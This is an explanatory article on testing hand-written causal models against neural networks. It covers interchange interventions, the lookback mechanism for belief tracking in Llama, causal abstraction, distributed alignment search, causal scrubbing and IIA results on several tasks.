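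An answer of 73 is evidence for a carry variable, but it also fits a network that stores the sum of the tens digits and adds it to the units at the end. The tens digits add up to 7 in the base and 6 in the source, so swapping that sum gives 60 + 13, which is also 73. The source's sum happens to be one lower than the base's, so swapping it in has the same effect on the tens as removing the carry.

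A different source input, 21 + 13, solves the problem. Its carry is also 0, but its tens digits add up to 3.

| What the swapped part of the network stores | Output with source 52 + 13 | Output with source 21 + 13 |
|---|---|---|
| The carry | 73 | 73 |
| The sum of the units | 75 | 74 |
| The sum of the tens | 73 | 43 |
| The whole answer | 65 | 34 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 83 | 83 |

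A researcher could notice the coincidence only by writing down the third model. One who had considered only K and S would have been satisfied with 52 + 13.

Choosing pairs at random would be worse. Of the 100 possible pairs of units digits, 45 produce a carry, so two randomly chosen sums have the same carry about half the time. When the carries match, swapping them should change nothing, so a part of the network with no role in addition would agree with the carry model on about half of all random pairs. Mueller and colleagues warn that naive sampling can leave out the cases that matter. In their example, the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47. Swapping the carry should give 32 instead of 42, while swapping the sum of the units would give 37 and swapping the sum of the tens would give 82.

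A pair for which the model predicts no change is still useful if a rival model predicts a change. With 29 + 19 as the source, the carry is 1, as in the base, so the carry model still predicts 83. The units sum to 18, so the rival model predicts 88.

The multiple-choice task needs a similar precaution. If the correct option is fourth in the base and second in the source, and both questions use the letters A to D, swapping either the position or the letter predicts B. Mueller and colleagues therefore also change the letters. If the source's options have the letters Q, R, S and T, swapping the position still predicts B, the second letter in the base, but swapping the letter predicts R.

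Computing the counterfactual labels is the easy part, because a program can carry out every swap once the mechanisms exist as code.

### A real case: tracking what characters believe

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) followed most of these steps on a harder task. They studied how Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, answers questions about what characters in a story believe. Psychologists study the same ability in people by using stories in which one character misses an event and so has a false belief about it.

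The researchers first had to make a dataset, because language models do poorly on most existing tests of this kind and the stories are hard to alter one element at a time. BigToM, the best existing dataset for their purpose, includes a story in which someone opens a gate to release water during a flood. If the gate stays closed instead, the rest of the story no longer makes sense.

Prakash and colleagues' own dataset, CausalToM, consists of very simple stories. In one, Bob and Carla are working in a restaurant. Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The characters, containers and contents come from lists of 103, 21 and 23 items, and each can change without affecting the others. The researchers told the network in the prompt to answer "unknown" if a character has no belief about a container. Llama was right 95.7 percent of the time on stories that don't mention who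 can see whom, and 99 percent on stories that do. They left out the examples it got wrong.

#### Exploratory patching

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are roughly words. It has a separate list of activations for each token at each layer, and its attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The answer comes from the activations at the last token of the prompt.

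Prakash and colleagues began without a detailed hypothesis. The question in the base input was about a character who wasn't in the story, so the correct answer was "unknown". The source input was the same except that the story included the character. The researchers copied activations from the source run into the base run, one token and one layer at a time, to see which copies changed the model's answer from "unknown" to "beer". They ran similar experiments on the containers and the contents.

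Information about the character and the container reached the last token first. In later layers, information about the drink went directly from the word "beer" to the last token and replaced the earlier information. This suggested that the network first finds the right part of the story and then retrieves the drink, but it didn't show what the network uses to find that part.

On the project's web page, Prakash and colleagues cite earlier studies that suggested an answer. Some of the same researchers had found that language models keep track of objects mainly by position, then use the position to fetch the word they need. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) had found directions in the activations that encode an "ordering ID", a label for whether something came first, second and so on. Changing the activations along those directions changed which contents the network assigned to each box.

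#### The draft model

The high-level model gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID. Bob, the bottle and the beer each get 1, and Carla, the cup and the coffee each get 2. The model then uses a procedure that Prakash and colleagues call a lookback, in which the network makes two copies of a piece of information. One copy, the address, stays at an earlier token next to some further information, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, moves to a later token. When the pointer matches the address, attention copies the payload to the later token.

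For the question "What does Carla believe the cup contains?", the model works as follows:

1. The address next to "beer" is (1, 1), for the first character and the first container, and the payload is 1. The address next to "coffee" is (2, 2), and the payload is 2.
2. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so the pointer is (2, 2). It matches the address next to "coffee", and the payload, 2, moves to the last token. This is the binding lookback.
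3. That 2 now serves as a pointer to the second drink. It matches "coffee", and the word itself moves to the last token. This is the answer lookback.

The model has no variable for what anybody believes. Each character in these stories knows only what he or she did, so it is enough to track which character, container and drink go together. Someone who drafted the model from the psychology of belief would probably have included a variable for what each character saw. The ordering IDs are easy to understand once explained, but they aren't an obvious guess for a task about beliefs.

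The published pseudocode for the causal model also has no rule for a pointer that matches neither address. This happens when the question is what Bob believes the cup contains, which gives the pointer (1, 2). The correct answer is "unknown", and Llama usually gives it. In some experiments the answer to the base question is "unknown", but the swap makes the pointer match an address, so the causal model still predicts a particular drink.

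#### Separating a position from a word

A simpler model would have only one stage, in which the network finds the right part of the story and immediately copies the word "coffee" to the last token. To tell the two apart, Prakash and colleagues used pairs like this one:

- base: Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. What does Carla believe the cup contains? (coffee)
- source: Carla fills a cup with tea, then Bob fills a bottle with water. What does Carla believe the cup contains? (tea)

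They then copied the activations at the last token from the source run into the base run. If those activations hold the word, the network should answer "tea". If they hold the ordering ID, its value is 1, because the tea came first in the source. The network should then answer "beer", the first drink in the base, even though "beer" isn't the right answer to either question. If the activations play no role, the answer should stay "coffee".

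Each model was right about the last token at some layers. Across 80 pairs of stories, copying the token's activations at layers 34 to 52 made the network answer "beer" almost every time, and copying them after layer 56 made it answer "tea". The network therefore has the position first and then uses it to retrieve the word, which matches the two-stage model. Prakash and colleagues could also limit the swap to 20 of the 8,192 dimensions at each token for the position, and 33 for the word.

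Each of the other parts of the model needed its own swap:

| Part of the model | Tokens where they swapped activations | Predicted change | Layers where the prediction held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering IDs of characters and containers | characters and containers in the story | coffee to beer | 20 to 34 |
| Addresses and payloads of the binding lookback | the two drinks | coffee to beer | 33 to 38 |
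| Pointer of the answer lookback | last token | coffee to beer | 34 to 52 |
| Payload of the answer lookback | last token | coffee to tea | after 56 |

For the second row, the source story has the same two sentences in the opposite order. Its activations for "beer" replace those for "beer" in the original story, so only the ordering information differs. If the network had used only the words, the swap would have had no effect.

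The swap in the first row produces "beer" only if the activations at the drinks stay fixed. Otherwise the addresses and the pointer change together and still match, so the causal model predicts that the answer will stay "coffee". When Prakash and colleagues let both change, the swap did stop producing "beer". I count this among their best evidence, because a less detailed explanation based on "information on the characters" gives no reason to expect it.

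With only two characters, two containers and two drinks, "first or second" is hard to distinguish from other two-valued labels, such as "last or not last". So Prakash and colleagues repeated the experiments with three of each on a smaller network, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and found the same two lookbacks.

#### Extending the model

The draft covers only stories in which nobody sees anyone else. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, Bob should know that the cup contains coffee, but the pointer (1, 2) still matches nothing. Prakash and colleagues extended the model with a third lookback, in which the sentence about who can see whom produces a "visibility ID". One copy of this ID is at that sentence and another is at the later tokens. When the copies match, attention brings forward information about the character whom Bob can see.

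The test used a base story in which the first character can't see the second, and a source story in which he can. A successful swap changes the answer from "unknown" to the drink. Swapping activations at the visibility sentence worked at layers 10 to 23, while swapping them at the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Neither swap worked in between.

The extended model could explain the gap. At those layers, the network has made both copies of the visibility ID but hasn't yet used them, so changing only one makes the two differ. If so, swapping both sets of tokens together should work, and it did from layer 10 onwards.

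Prakash and colleagues could not determine what the payload of this third lookback represents. They suspect it is the ordering ID of the character whom Bob can see. In a further experiment, they stopped the visibility sentence from using information from earlier sentences, and the swaps worked less well. This fits their guess but doesn't confirm it. The finished model therefore contains a variable with a known effect and a rough location, but no settled interpretation.

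They found the same overall pattern in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, though they didn't repeat the narrower swaps on particular dimensions. Llama-3-70B-Instruct also gave similar results on BigToM, where they could run only some of the experiments. The ordering IDs had the same role there but occupied different dimensions of the activations, so the high-level model carried over to the new stories better than the locations of its variables did.

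### The costs of writing models by hand

The stories in CausalToM are at most five sentences long, and explaining how one network handles them required a new dataset, several kinds of source input, and a separate experiment for almost every variable. More complicated stories quickly become unsuitable because the networks show no reliable behaviour to explain. When the stories had three characters and sentences about who can see whom, none of the three networks that Prakash and colleagues tried was consistently right.

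The method also depends on researchers thinking of the right model. The Stanford AI Lab post warns that researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss structure in the network. Its example is a network that adds three numbers, perhaps by adding the first two and then the third. Suppose the base input is 1, 3, 5 and the source input is 4, 5, 6. Replacing the base's sum of the first two numbers with the source's should then give 9 + 5 = 14. But the network could equally well add the last two numbers first, in which case replacing their sum gives 1 + 11 = 12. A researcher testing only the first model would record 12 as a failure, even though it is a strong hint that the network adds the last two numbers first.

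The alternatives are easy to list for a task with three numbers, but nobody knows how many there are for a task like understanding a story. Mueller and colleagues also note that a network's concepts may be unrelated to the ones people use for the same task.

When a test fails, researchers often can't tell why. Suppose a researcher copies the activations that she thinks hold the carry from the network's run on 21 + 13 into its run on 36 + 47, and the network still answers 83. The network may have no carry variable, or it may have one at a different layer or token. She may also have copied the activations of only some of the neurons involved, or left a second copy of the carry unchanged. The Stanford AI Lab calls the number of ways to match variables to groups of neurons astronomically large, so researchers can't try them all. They use rougher methods to decide where to look, such as training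 a small classifier to read the variable from the activations.

In the visibility experiments, swapping either set of tokens alone had no effect between layers 24 and 31. A researcher who stopped there could have wrongly concluded that the network wasn't using the visibility information at those layers. Prakash and colleagues tried swapping both sets because their causal model already included two copies.

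## How is a hand-written model tested against the network?

A high-level model makes no predictions about a network's internals until a researcher specifies which parts of the network correspond to which variables. This correspondence was easy to see in the toy network for the equality task, because two neurons stood for B1 and two others for B2. In a trained network, researchers have to search for it. The theory of causal abstraction defines this correspondence and provides a way to measure how closely a proposed one fits the definition.

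### Exact transformation

The most general definition is exact transformation, which Geiger, Harding and Icard adapt from Rubenstein's work. A high-level model H is an exact transformation of a low-level model L if

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every low-level intervention i that has a translation.

- L_i is the low-level model after intervention i, which might fix two neurons to particular values.
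- Run gives the values that all the variables take when a model runs.
- τ (tau) translates a full list of low-level values into high-level values.
- ω (omega) translates a low-level intervention into a high-level one.

The equation compares two ways to compute high-level values. A researcher can intervene on the network L, run it, and translate the resulting values into those of the high-level model H. Or she can translate the intervention first, apply it to H, and run H. If H is an exact transformation of L, both methods always give the same high-level values.

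Some low-level interventions correspond to nothing in the high-level model, which is usually the case when fixing one neuron out of a group of ten. The definition places no requirements on these interventions, but it does require every high-level intervention to have at least one low-level counterpart. Otherwise, a researcher could leave untranslated every intervention that would reveal a mismatch and then claim a perfect match.

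The definition puts few other limits on τ. For example, τ can mix variables, as in the re-carved circuit, where we need both D1 and D2 to work out B2.

### Constructive abstraction

Constructive abstraction is a stricter relation that translates variables group by group. Each high-level variable X has its own group of low-level variables, written Π_X, and no low-level variable belongs to two groups. A function π_X maps the values in the group to a value of X. The high-level model leaves out low-level variables that belong to no group. Only interventions that fix whole groups count.

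Geiger, Harding and Icard's version of the toy network has thirteen variables: four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons, and an output y. The first hidden layer is the familiar n1 to n4. With d1 for n1 + n2 and d2 for n3 + n4, the rest of the network computes

- m1 = ReLU(d1 − d2), m2 = ReLU(d2 − d1), m3 = d1, m4 = d2
- y = ReLU(m1 + m2 − 0.99 × m3 − 0.99 × m4)

The answer is yes if y is 0. The final ReLU turns the earlier result of −1.98 into 0. If both −0.99 values were +0.99, an input with two differing pairs would give 1.98, and the network would wrongly answer no.

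| High-level variable | Low-level group | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3, A4 | x1, x2, x3, x4, one each | the same value |
| B1 | n1 and n2 | 1 if n1 = n2, otherwise 0 |
| B2 | n3 and n4 | 1 if n3 = n4, otherwise 0 |
| C | y | 1 if y is 0 or less, otherwise 0 |
| none | m1, m2, m3, m4 | dropped |

On the base input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first hidden layer is 0, 0, 0, 1, the second is 0, 1, 0, 1, and y is 0.01, which means no. On the source input (0, 1, 0, 0), the first hidden layer is 0, 1, 0, 0. Copying n1 and n2 from the source into the base changes the base's first hidden layer to 0, 1, 0, 1. The second layer becomes 0, 0, 1, 1 and y becomes 0, which means yes. These values translate to B1 = 0, B2 = 0 and C = 1. Intervening on the high-level model gives the same result. B2 is already 0 on this base, and setting B1 to 0 makes C equal to 1.

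We can check all the remaining swaps at once. Each hidden pair is always (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1), so d1 and d2 are each 0 or 1, and y depends only on d1 and d2.

| d1 | d2 | y | Network's answer | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | no | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | no | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network's answer matches C in all four rows, so the high-level model is a constructive abstraction of this network.

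This holds only if the interventions use values that some input produces. No input makes n1 and n2 both 1, because x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 can't both be positive. If a researcher set both to 1, the rule for B1 would map them to "same", since they are equal. But d1 would be 2, so with a matching second pair, y would be 0.02 and the network would answer no, while the high-level model predicts yes. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore leave the translation undefined for such values. Interchange interventions avoid the problem because the values they paste into a group come from a real run.

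Geiger and colleagues show in *Causal Abstraction* that any grouping of this kind amounts to three simplifications. Here, the first drops m1 to m4, the second merges n1 with n2 and n3 with n4, and the third merges the values (1, 0) and (0, 1) into the value "different". Merging values is safe only if they have the same effects on the rest of the system. Total cholesterol fails because it merges values that have different effects.

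### Variables that share neurons

Researchers have known since the 1980s that trained networks seldom give each variable its own neurons. Training rewards correct outputs, and a network can produce those without keeping the variables separate.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two hidden neurons that computes "p and q". The inputs x1 and x2 are 1 for true and 0 for false.

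- h1 = 0.94 × x1 − 0.34 × x2
- h2 = 0.34 × x1 + 0.94 × x2

The answer is yes if h1 + h2 is greater than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the hidden layer rotates the point (x1, x2) by 20 degrees around the origin.

The high-level model has a variable V1 that stores p, a variable V2 that stores q, and an output that is yes if both are true. Suppose a researcher guesses that h1 is V1. She takes a base input where only q is true and a source input where both are true. Copying V1 from the source into the base should change the answer to yes. In the network, h1 from the source run (0.60) and h2 from the base run (0.94) add up to 1.54, so the answer stays no.

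If she rotates the activations back by 20 degrees, she gets two numbers, z1 and z2, that equal x1 and x2. Copying z1 from the source gives (1, 1). Rotating that pair forward again gives activations of 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, and the answer is yes. The network does contain V1, but it is spread across both neurons rather than held in either one alone.

An alignment map is the function that re-describes the activations. It must be invertible so that the researcher can change the new description and turn it back into activations that the later layers can use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) writes the map as z = A(h), where h is the list of activations. The new list z has a separate block for each high-level variable and a leftover block for activity that doesn't affect the behaviour.

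Geiger, Harding and Icard build the map into their definition of implementation. On their account, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network after a suitable re-description. Because allowing every re-description is too permissive, researchers usually allow only rotations, which are enough if networks encode variables in linear subspaces of their activations. This assumption is known as the linear representation hypothesis. (A linear subspace is the set of points we can reach by combining a few fixed directions.)

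### Counting the swaps

Since the match is seldom perfect, researchers report interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the counterfactual label:

IIA = swaps that give the predicted output ÷ swaps tried

The "p and q" network has four possible inputs, so there are sixteen combinations of base and source for swapping V1. With the 20-degree correction, all sixteen give the predicted answer. The wrong alignment, in which h1 stands for V1, still has an IIA of 94 percent, because fifteen of the sixteen give the predicted answer and only the swap described above fails.

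The score is so high because most of these swaps are easy. The counterfactual label is "no" in twelve of the sixteen, so a network that always answered "no" would score 75 percent. Swapping a part of the network that has no effect would also score 75 percent, because only four swaps should change the answer. Of those four, h1 gets three right, and a part with no effect gets none right.

Because IIA compares only final outputs, slightly different maps can get the same score. A correction that is three degrees off in either direction still gets all sixteen swaps right.

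IIA is one of many possible measures. *Causal Abstraction* lets a researcher choose how to compare the two models' results, which interventions to include and how often, and how to combine the comparisons into one number. IIA counts exact matches and takes the average. Someone worried about rare but dangerous failures might prefer to use the worst case, and h1 fails on that measure.

### Distributed alignment search

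The angle in the example is known because somebody built the network. For a trained network, Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the rotation by gradient descent, adjusting it in small steps to reduce errors. To look for B1 in a network trained on the equality task, a researcher would proceed as follows:

1. Choose a layer with n neurons and a subspace size k, the number of dimensions that B1 may occupy. (In a language model, she also chooses a token.)
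2. Draw many pairs of base and source inputs, and use the high-level model to compute the counterfactual label for each. Set some pairs aside.
3. Start with an orthogonal matrix R, an n-by-n table of numbers. Multiplying the activations by R rotates them, and possibly reflects them, without changing any lengths or angles.
4. Run the network on the base and the source, and multiply each list of activations by R.
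5. Replace the first k numbers of the rotated base list with those of the rotated source list. Leave the other numbers alone.
6. Multiply by the inverse of R to get ordinary activations back, and let the later layers compute the output.
7. Compare the output with the counterfactual label, and adjust R so that the label becomes more probable.
8. Repeat steps 4 to 7 over many pairs. Then fix R and measure IIA on the pairs set aside.

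The network's weights stay fixed throughout, as does the high-level model. Only R changes. Steps 4 to 6 come down to one formula:

new activations = R⁻¹(P0 × R × h_base + P1 × R × h_source)

P1 keeps the first k numbers and sets the rest to zero, while P0 does the opposite. To look for B1 and B2 together, the researcher assigns the next k numbers to a second source.

Gradient descent can't maximize IIA directly, because a count of correct answers changes in jumps. Step 7 uses cross-entropy instead, a measure of error that shrinks smoothly as the network gives the label a higher probability.

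The rotation R should be tested on pairs that were not used to train it, because it can fit chance patterns in the training pairs. For a layer of 4,096 activations, R contains 16.8 million numbers. Geiger, Wu and colleagues' published tables report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on the pairs that trained the rotation, which is a weaker test. Choosing the best of several layers and sizes is also a kind of fitting, so the final score should come from pairs that were not used to make that choice.

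A simpler way to find a direction is to train a linear probe, a small classifier that researchers use to decide where to look. The network may not use the direction the probe finds, whereas DAS searches for a direction where a swap has the predicted effect. But researchers can test the probe's direction with the same swaps if they first rotate the activations so that this direction becomes a single coordinate.

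DAS uses the hand-written model only to produce the counterfactual labels. A rival model gives different labels, so it needs its own search, preferably at the same layer and with the same k. DAS can therefore find a variable in the network only after someone has proposed it.

### Boundless DAS

The subspace size k is hard to choose, because B1 may not fit in a subspace that is too small, while swapping one that is too large may carry over other information from the source. A layer with 1,024 activations allows 1,024 sizes, and DAS needs a separate search for each one the researcher wants to try.

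Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, replaced this choice with a boundary that gradient descent learns together with the rotation. In their method, Boundless DAS, each rotated number is at first a blend of base and source. For a variable whose block begins at the first coordinate, the source's share of coordinate j is roughly

sigmoid((b − j) ÷ β)

where sigmoid is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, b is the learned boundary, and β controls how sharp the boundary is. If b is 10 and β is 1, the source supplies about 73 percent of coordinate 9 and 12 percent of coordinate 12. Training gradually lowers β. At 0.1, the shares are almost exactly 100 percent and 0 percent, so the blend has become an ordinary swap. For the final test, the researchers round every share to 0 or 1. If the boundary shrinks to zero during training, the search has found nothing useful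 at that location.

Boundless DAS doesn't choose where in the network to search. Wu and colleagues used it on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, which had to say whether a price lay between two bounds. They searched seven of the layers, at every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. As a control, they also searched at the token just before the price, where Alpaca can't yet have compared the price with anything because it processes text from left to right.

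### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by Chan and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests a hypothesis by replacing all the activations that could be replaced without changing the network's behaviour if the hypothesis were true. It then measures how much of the network's performance remains.

Suppose the base is triangle, triangle, triangle, square, and the hypothesis is the usual model with B1 and B2. The neurons for B1 can take their activations from any input whose first two shapes match, such as two pentagons. The neurons for B2 can take theirs from any input whose last two shapes differ. Everything that is irrelevant under the hypothesis takes its activations from random inputs. The procedure works backwards from the output, so the pasted activations already contain earlier replacements. If the hypothesis is right, the network's output is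 still no.

In causal scrubbing, the expected answer is always the network's original answer. For example, the hypothesis might be that the network uses a carry to compute 36 + 47. Causal scrubbing could replace the carry's activations with those from 29 + 19, which also has a carry, and the expected answer would still be 83. It would never use activations from 21 + 13, which has no carry and for which an interchange intervention predicts 73. Geiger and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* that causal scrubbing uses the high-level model only to select source inputs and never intervenes on it. It therefore can't test the model's predictions for combinations that don't occur naturally, such as units digits of 6 and 7 with no carry.

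Causal scrubbing is stricter than an interchange intervention about what the hypothesis leaves out. An interchange intervention keeps everything outside the swapped part at its values from the base run. If the network also needs an attention head that the hypothesis omits, swapping the carry may still give the predicted answer, 73, because that head is working normally. Causal scrubbing replaces the head's activations with ones from unrelated sums, so performance drops.

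A vague hypothesis scores well on this test because it allows few replacements. If it claims that every part of the network and every detail of the input matters, nothing can be replaced, so the network keeps all of its performance. A good score is stronger evidence for a hypothesis that allows more replacements.

### What the scores support

#### A high score

In the standard definition, as given in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), an IIA of 100 percent for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the hand-written model and the network. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model with this score describes a correct causal structure of the network, though perhaps not the only one.

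Researchers test a sample of swaps. If 1,000 independent swaps all succeed, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3 percent. That estimate applies only to pairs drawn in the same way, so Wu and colleagues also keep the rotation fixed and change the task. They use a different price range, put irrelevant text before the instruction, or ask for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". These checks matter because a flexible search can sometimes find an effective direction by chance, even in a network with random weights.

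A high score for B1 can also hide how the network stores it. The subspace might contain the identities of the first two objects, which a later layer compares. Copying both identities from the source also copies whether they match, so every swap of B1 would come out as predicted. To detect this, Geiger, Wu and colleagues learn a second rotation inside the subspace and try to swap the identity of one object alone. If that works, the subspace holds the objects' identities, and the network can later compute from them whether the first pair matches. They ran this check on two tasks and got opposite results.

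#### A middling score

A score of 70 percent is hard to interpret without a floor and a ceiling. Wu and colleagues estimate the floor by replacing the learned rotation with a random one. The floor was about 50 percent for two of the four high-level models they tested on the price task, and about 60 percent for the other two because their labels were less evenly balanced. The ceiling is roughly the network's accuracy on the task, which was 85 percent. With a floor of 60 percent and a ceiling of 85, a score of 72 is about halfway between them.

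The ceiling isn't strict, because some swaps happen to put the network in a better state than before, and a high-level model that also described the network's errors could in principle reach 100 percent.

Formally, a middling score means that the high-level model is an approximate abstraction of the network, and the score is the average degree of match. The score alone isn't enough to determine why the match is imperfect. The network may follow the model on only some inputs, the proposed variable may only resemble the one the network uses, or the search may have stopped at a poor rotation. Before drawing any conclusion, I would look at which swaps fail, since failures that share a feature often suggest a better model. I would also compare rival models at the same location, each against its own floor.

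#### A failed search

A low score shows only that this search didn't find this variable at this location. Wu and colleagues point out that the network may still encode the variable in a strongly non-linear way, which no rotation can isolate. Gradient descent can also get stuck, so they start each search from three random points and keep the best result.

A negative result is more convincing if the same search finds the variable in a network known to contain it. A researcher could build such a network, scramble its activations with a random rotation, and check that DAS recovers the variable.

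For a small network, a researcher can test every possible group of neurons. If none matches the variable, this rules out any alignment with a group of neurons, but not other kinds of alignment. In the "p and q" network, neither neuron matches V1, nor do both together, but a rotation of 20 degrees isolates V1 perfectly.

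## What have tests of hand-written models found?

The first tests of this kind used natural language inference, a task in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. The Stanford AI Lab post dates an early version of the method to 2020 and a more developed one to 2021.

The 2021 study used MQNLI, a corpus of sentences with several quantifiers such as "every" and "some". The corpus came from a causal model based on natural logic, which infers the relation between two sentences from the relations between their matching words. "Bread" is more specific than "food", so "eats bread" is more specific than "eats food", and "every baker eats bread" implies "every baker eats food". Each relation is a variable in the model, and the variables form a tree that follows the grammar of the sentence. A network based on the language model BERT matched parts of the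 tree, while a simpler baseline network matched none of it.

### Neurons and rotated directions

Those early tests assumed that each high-level variable has its own neurons. Geiger and colleagues dropped this assumption when they introduced DAS, and their results on the equality task show how much it had mattered. The table gives the best IIA in the first layer of their trained networks, where chance is about 50 percent.

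| High-level model | Learned rotation (DAS) | Search over groups of neurons | Neurons closest to the learned rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 and B2 | 100% | 60% | 73% |
| B1 only | 99% | 64% | 60% |
| Identity of the first object | 52% | 50% | 46% |

With a rotation, the model matches the network perfectly, at least on the pairs used to train the rotation. A researcher who had looked only at neurons would have concluded that the network doesn't compute B1 and B2, though the search over groups tried only adjacent neurons and so could have missed better groups. In the second layer, the model with both comparisons never scored above 67 percent, probably because the network has started to combine them by that point.

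The model with B1 alone scores almost as well as the full one, but the two are compatible, since a network that computes both comparisons also computes the first. The main alternative is a model that stores the first object and leaves every comparison to the end, and it did no better than chance. Geiger and colleagues also tried to swap the identity of one object inside the subspace for B1. That scored 50 or 51 percent, so the subspace seems to hold the comparison rather than the objects.

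The same check gave the opposite result on a second task, MoNLI, another inference corpus, in which the two sentences differ in one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" makes "A man is talking to someone in a car" true, because a taxi is a car. Negation reverses the relation, so people who are not playing sitars may still be playing other instruments. The hand-written model has one variable for whether the first of the two differing words entails the second, and another for whether the sentences contain a negation.

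Geiger and colleagues tested a hand-written model with a variable for entailment between two words on a BERT network that they had fine-tuned until it got every example right. They searched for a rotation of the activations at the token from which BERT makes its final classification. In layer 9 the model reached 100 percent, against 51 percent for the closest neurons. But a second rotation could then split the entailment variable into the identities of the two words, with scores of 97 to 98 percent. Layer 9 was therefore storing both words, such as "taxi" and "car", and a later layer could compute the relation between them.

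A rival model whose only variable was the identity of the first word had already scored as high as 96 percent, which hinted that the network had not yet computed the linguistic concept. But a researcher who stopped at the first perfect score would have concluded that it had.

### Comparing a price with two bounds

Each of those networks had learned a single task. To test whether the method would work on a general-purpose language model, Wu and colleagues gave Alpaca the price task, with bounds such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars and prices from 0.00 to 9.99. They kept the gap between the bounds at 2.50 to 7.50 dollars because Alpaca made too many mistakes outside that range.

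They wrote four high-level models, all of which solve the task perfectly:

| Model | Variables to look for in the network | Floor | Highest IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | whether the price is above the lower bound | about 50% | 90% |
| Left and right boundary | the same, and whether the price is below the upper bound | about 50% | 86% |
| Mid-point distance | the mid-point between the bounds | about 60% | 70% |
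| Bracket identity | the two bounds, stored together | about 60% | 72% |

A made-up pair of inputs shows how the predictions differ. In the base, the bounds are 3.00 and 8.00 and the price is 2.00. In the source, the bounds are 4.00 and 9.00 and the price is 9.50. Both answers are no. The source price is above its lower bound, so copying that fact into the base makes the base price count as above 3.00. The base price is also below 8.00, so both boundary models predict yes.

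The mid-point model predicts "no" because copying the source's mid-point, 6.50, puts it 4.50 away from the base price, and the base's maximum distance is 2.50. The bracket model also predicts "no" because the base price, 2.00, isn't between 4.00 and 9.00.

The two boundary models scored at or above Alpaca's own accuracy of 85 percent. The left-boundary model is part of the other, so the two are again compatible. Wu and colleagues attribute the larger model's slightly lower score to the difficulty of aligning two variables at once. The other two models scored above their floors, but this is weak evidence for them. They predict the same output as the boundary models on many pairs of inputs, and that overlap can raise the scores a search finds for them.

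For the boundary models, scores were high around layer 10, a token or two after the price, and again in later layers at the final token of the prompt, but lower at the tokens in between. Wu and colleagues infer that Alpaca makes the comparisons soon after it processes the price and later copies the results to the position where it produces its answer. The scores for the mid-point and bracket models did not show this pattern. Where the search succeeded, each variable took up only 5 to 10 percent of the activations at a token.

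#### New prompts

For the left-boundary model, Wu and colleagues trained a rotation with the bounds fixed at 5.49 and 8.49, then froze it and tested it with bounds of 2.51 and 5.51. IIA was 94 percent with the original bounds and 95 percent with the new ones. The second result strengthens the evidence for the model, because a direction that recorded only whether the price was above 5.49 would have done well in training but failed with the new bounds, where a price of 4 dollars is above the lower bound.

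For the model with both boundaries, IIA fell from 86 to 83 percent when one of 20 irrelevant passages came before the instruction. It was also 83 percent when the answers were "True" and "False". In the second test, the scores changed most in the top layers at the final token, so the comparisons seem not to depend on the answer words until shortly before Alpaca answers.

Wu and colleagues also collected 1,000 inputs that Alpaca gets wrong. On these inputs, the highest IIA for the two-boundary model was 71 percent, and the pattern of scores across layers and tokens was still similar to the original (correlation 0.84). They suggest that Alpaca handles these inputs in the same way and narrowly misses the right answer.

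As a control, the search was also run on the first layer of a LLaMA network of the same size with random weights. Scores ranged from 0 to 69 percent depending on the token, while always giving the most common label would have scored 66 percent. At some tokens, the search had found a direction that pushed the output towards "yes" or "no" without distinguishing between them. The search could just as well find a direction that pushed the output towards "dog" or "give". The score fell to 0 on every change of prompt and on a second random network, whereas Alpaca's score had barely changed.

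### The same tests across five tasks

In a study of one task, the researchers pick the task, the variables and the input pairs, so its score is hard to compare with anyone else's. The causal-variable track of MIB fixes these choices for everybody. Mueller and colleagues wrote the following high-level models for it:

- **Colour questions.** The network finds the position of the correct option and then fetches its letter.
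- **Science questions.** The model is the same, but the questions come from ARC, a set of school science questions, and the answer isn't in the prompt.
- **Cities.** There is a variable each for a city's country, continent and language. The output is whichever one the prompt asks for.
- **Addition.** The variable to find is the carry.
- **Names.** In sentences like the one about Mary and John, one variable records the position of the repeated name and another records which name it is.

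The methods differ in how they divide up the activations. The crudest swaps all the activations at a token. Three others swap only selected neurons, principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most), or features from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. These three methods use the high-level model to choose among predefined parts, while DAS also uses it to learn the directions themselves.

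These are the results for Llama-3.1 8B, with IIA at the best layer first and the average over layers in brackets:

| Variable | Everything | Neurons | Principal components | Autoencoder features | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, colour questions | 68 (46) | 73 (66) | 74 (53) | 65 (58) | 91 (77) |
| Position, science questions | 72 (47) | 82 (69) | 83 (72) | 67 (55) | 84 (74) |
| Continent | 62 (53) | 80 (68) | 74 (62) | 72 (64) | 83 (75) |
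| Country | 53 (47) | 59 (53) | 54 (48) | 57 (50) | 64 (58) |
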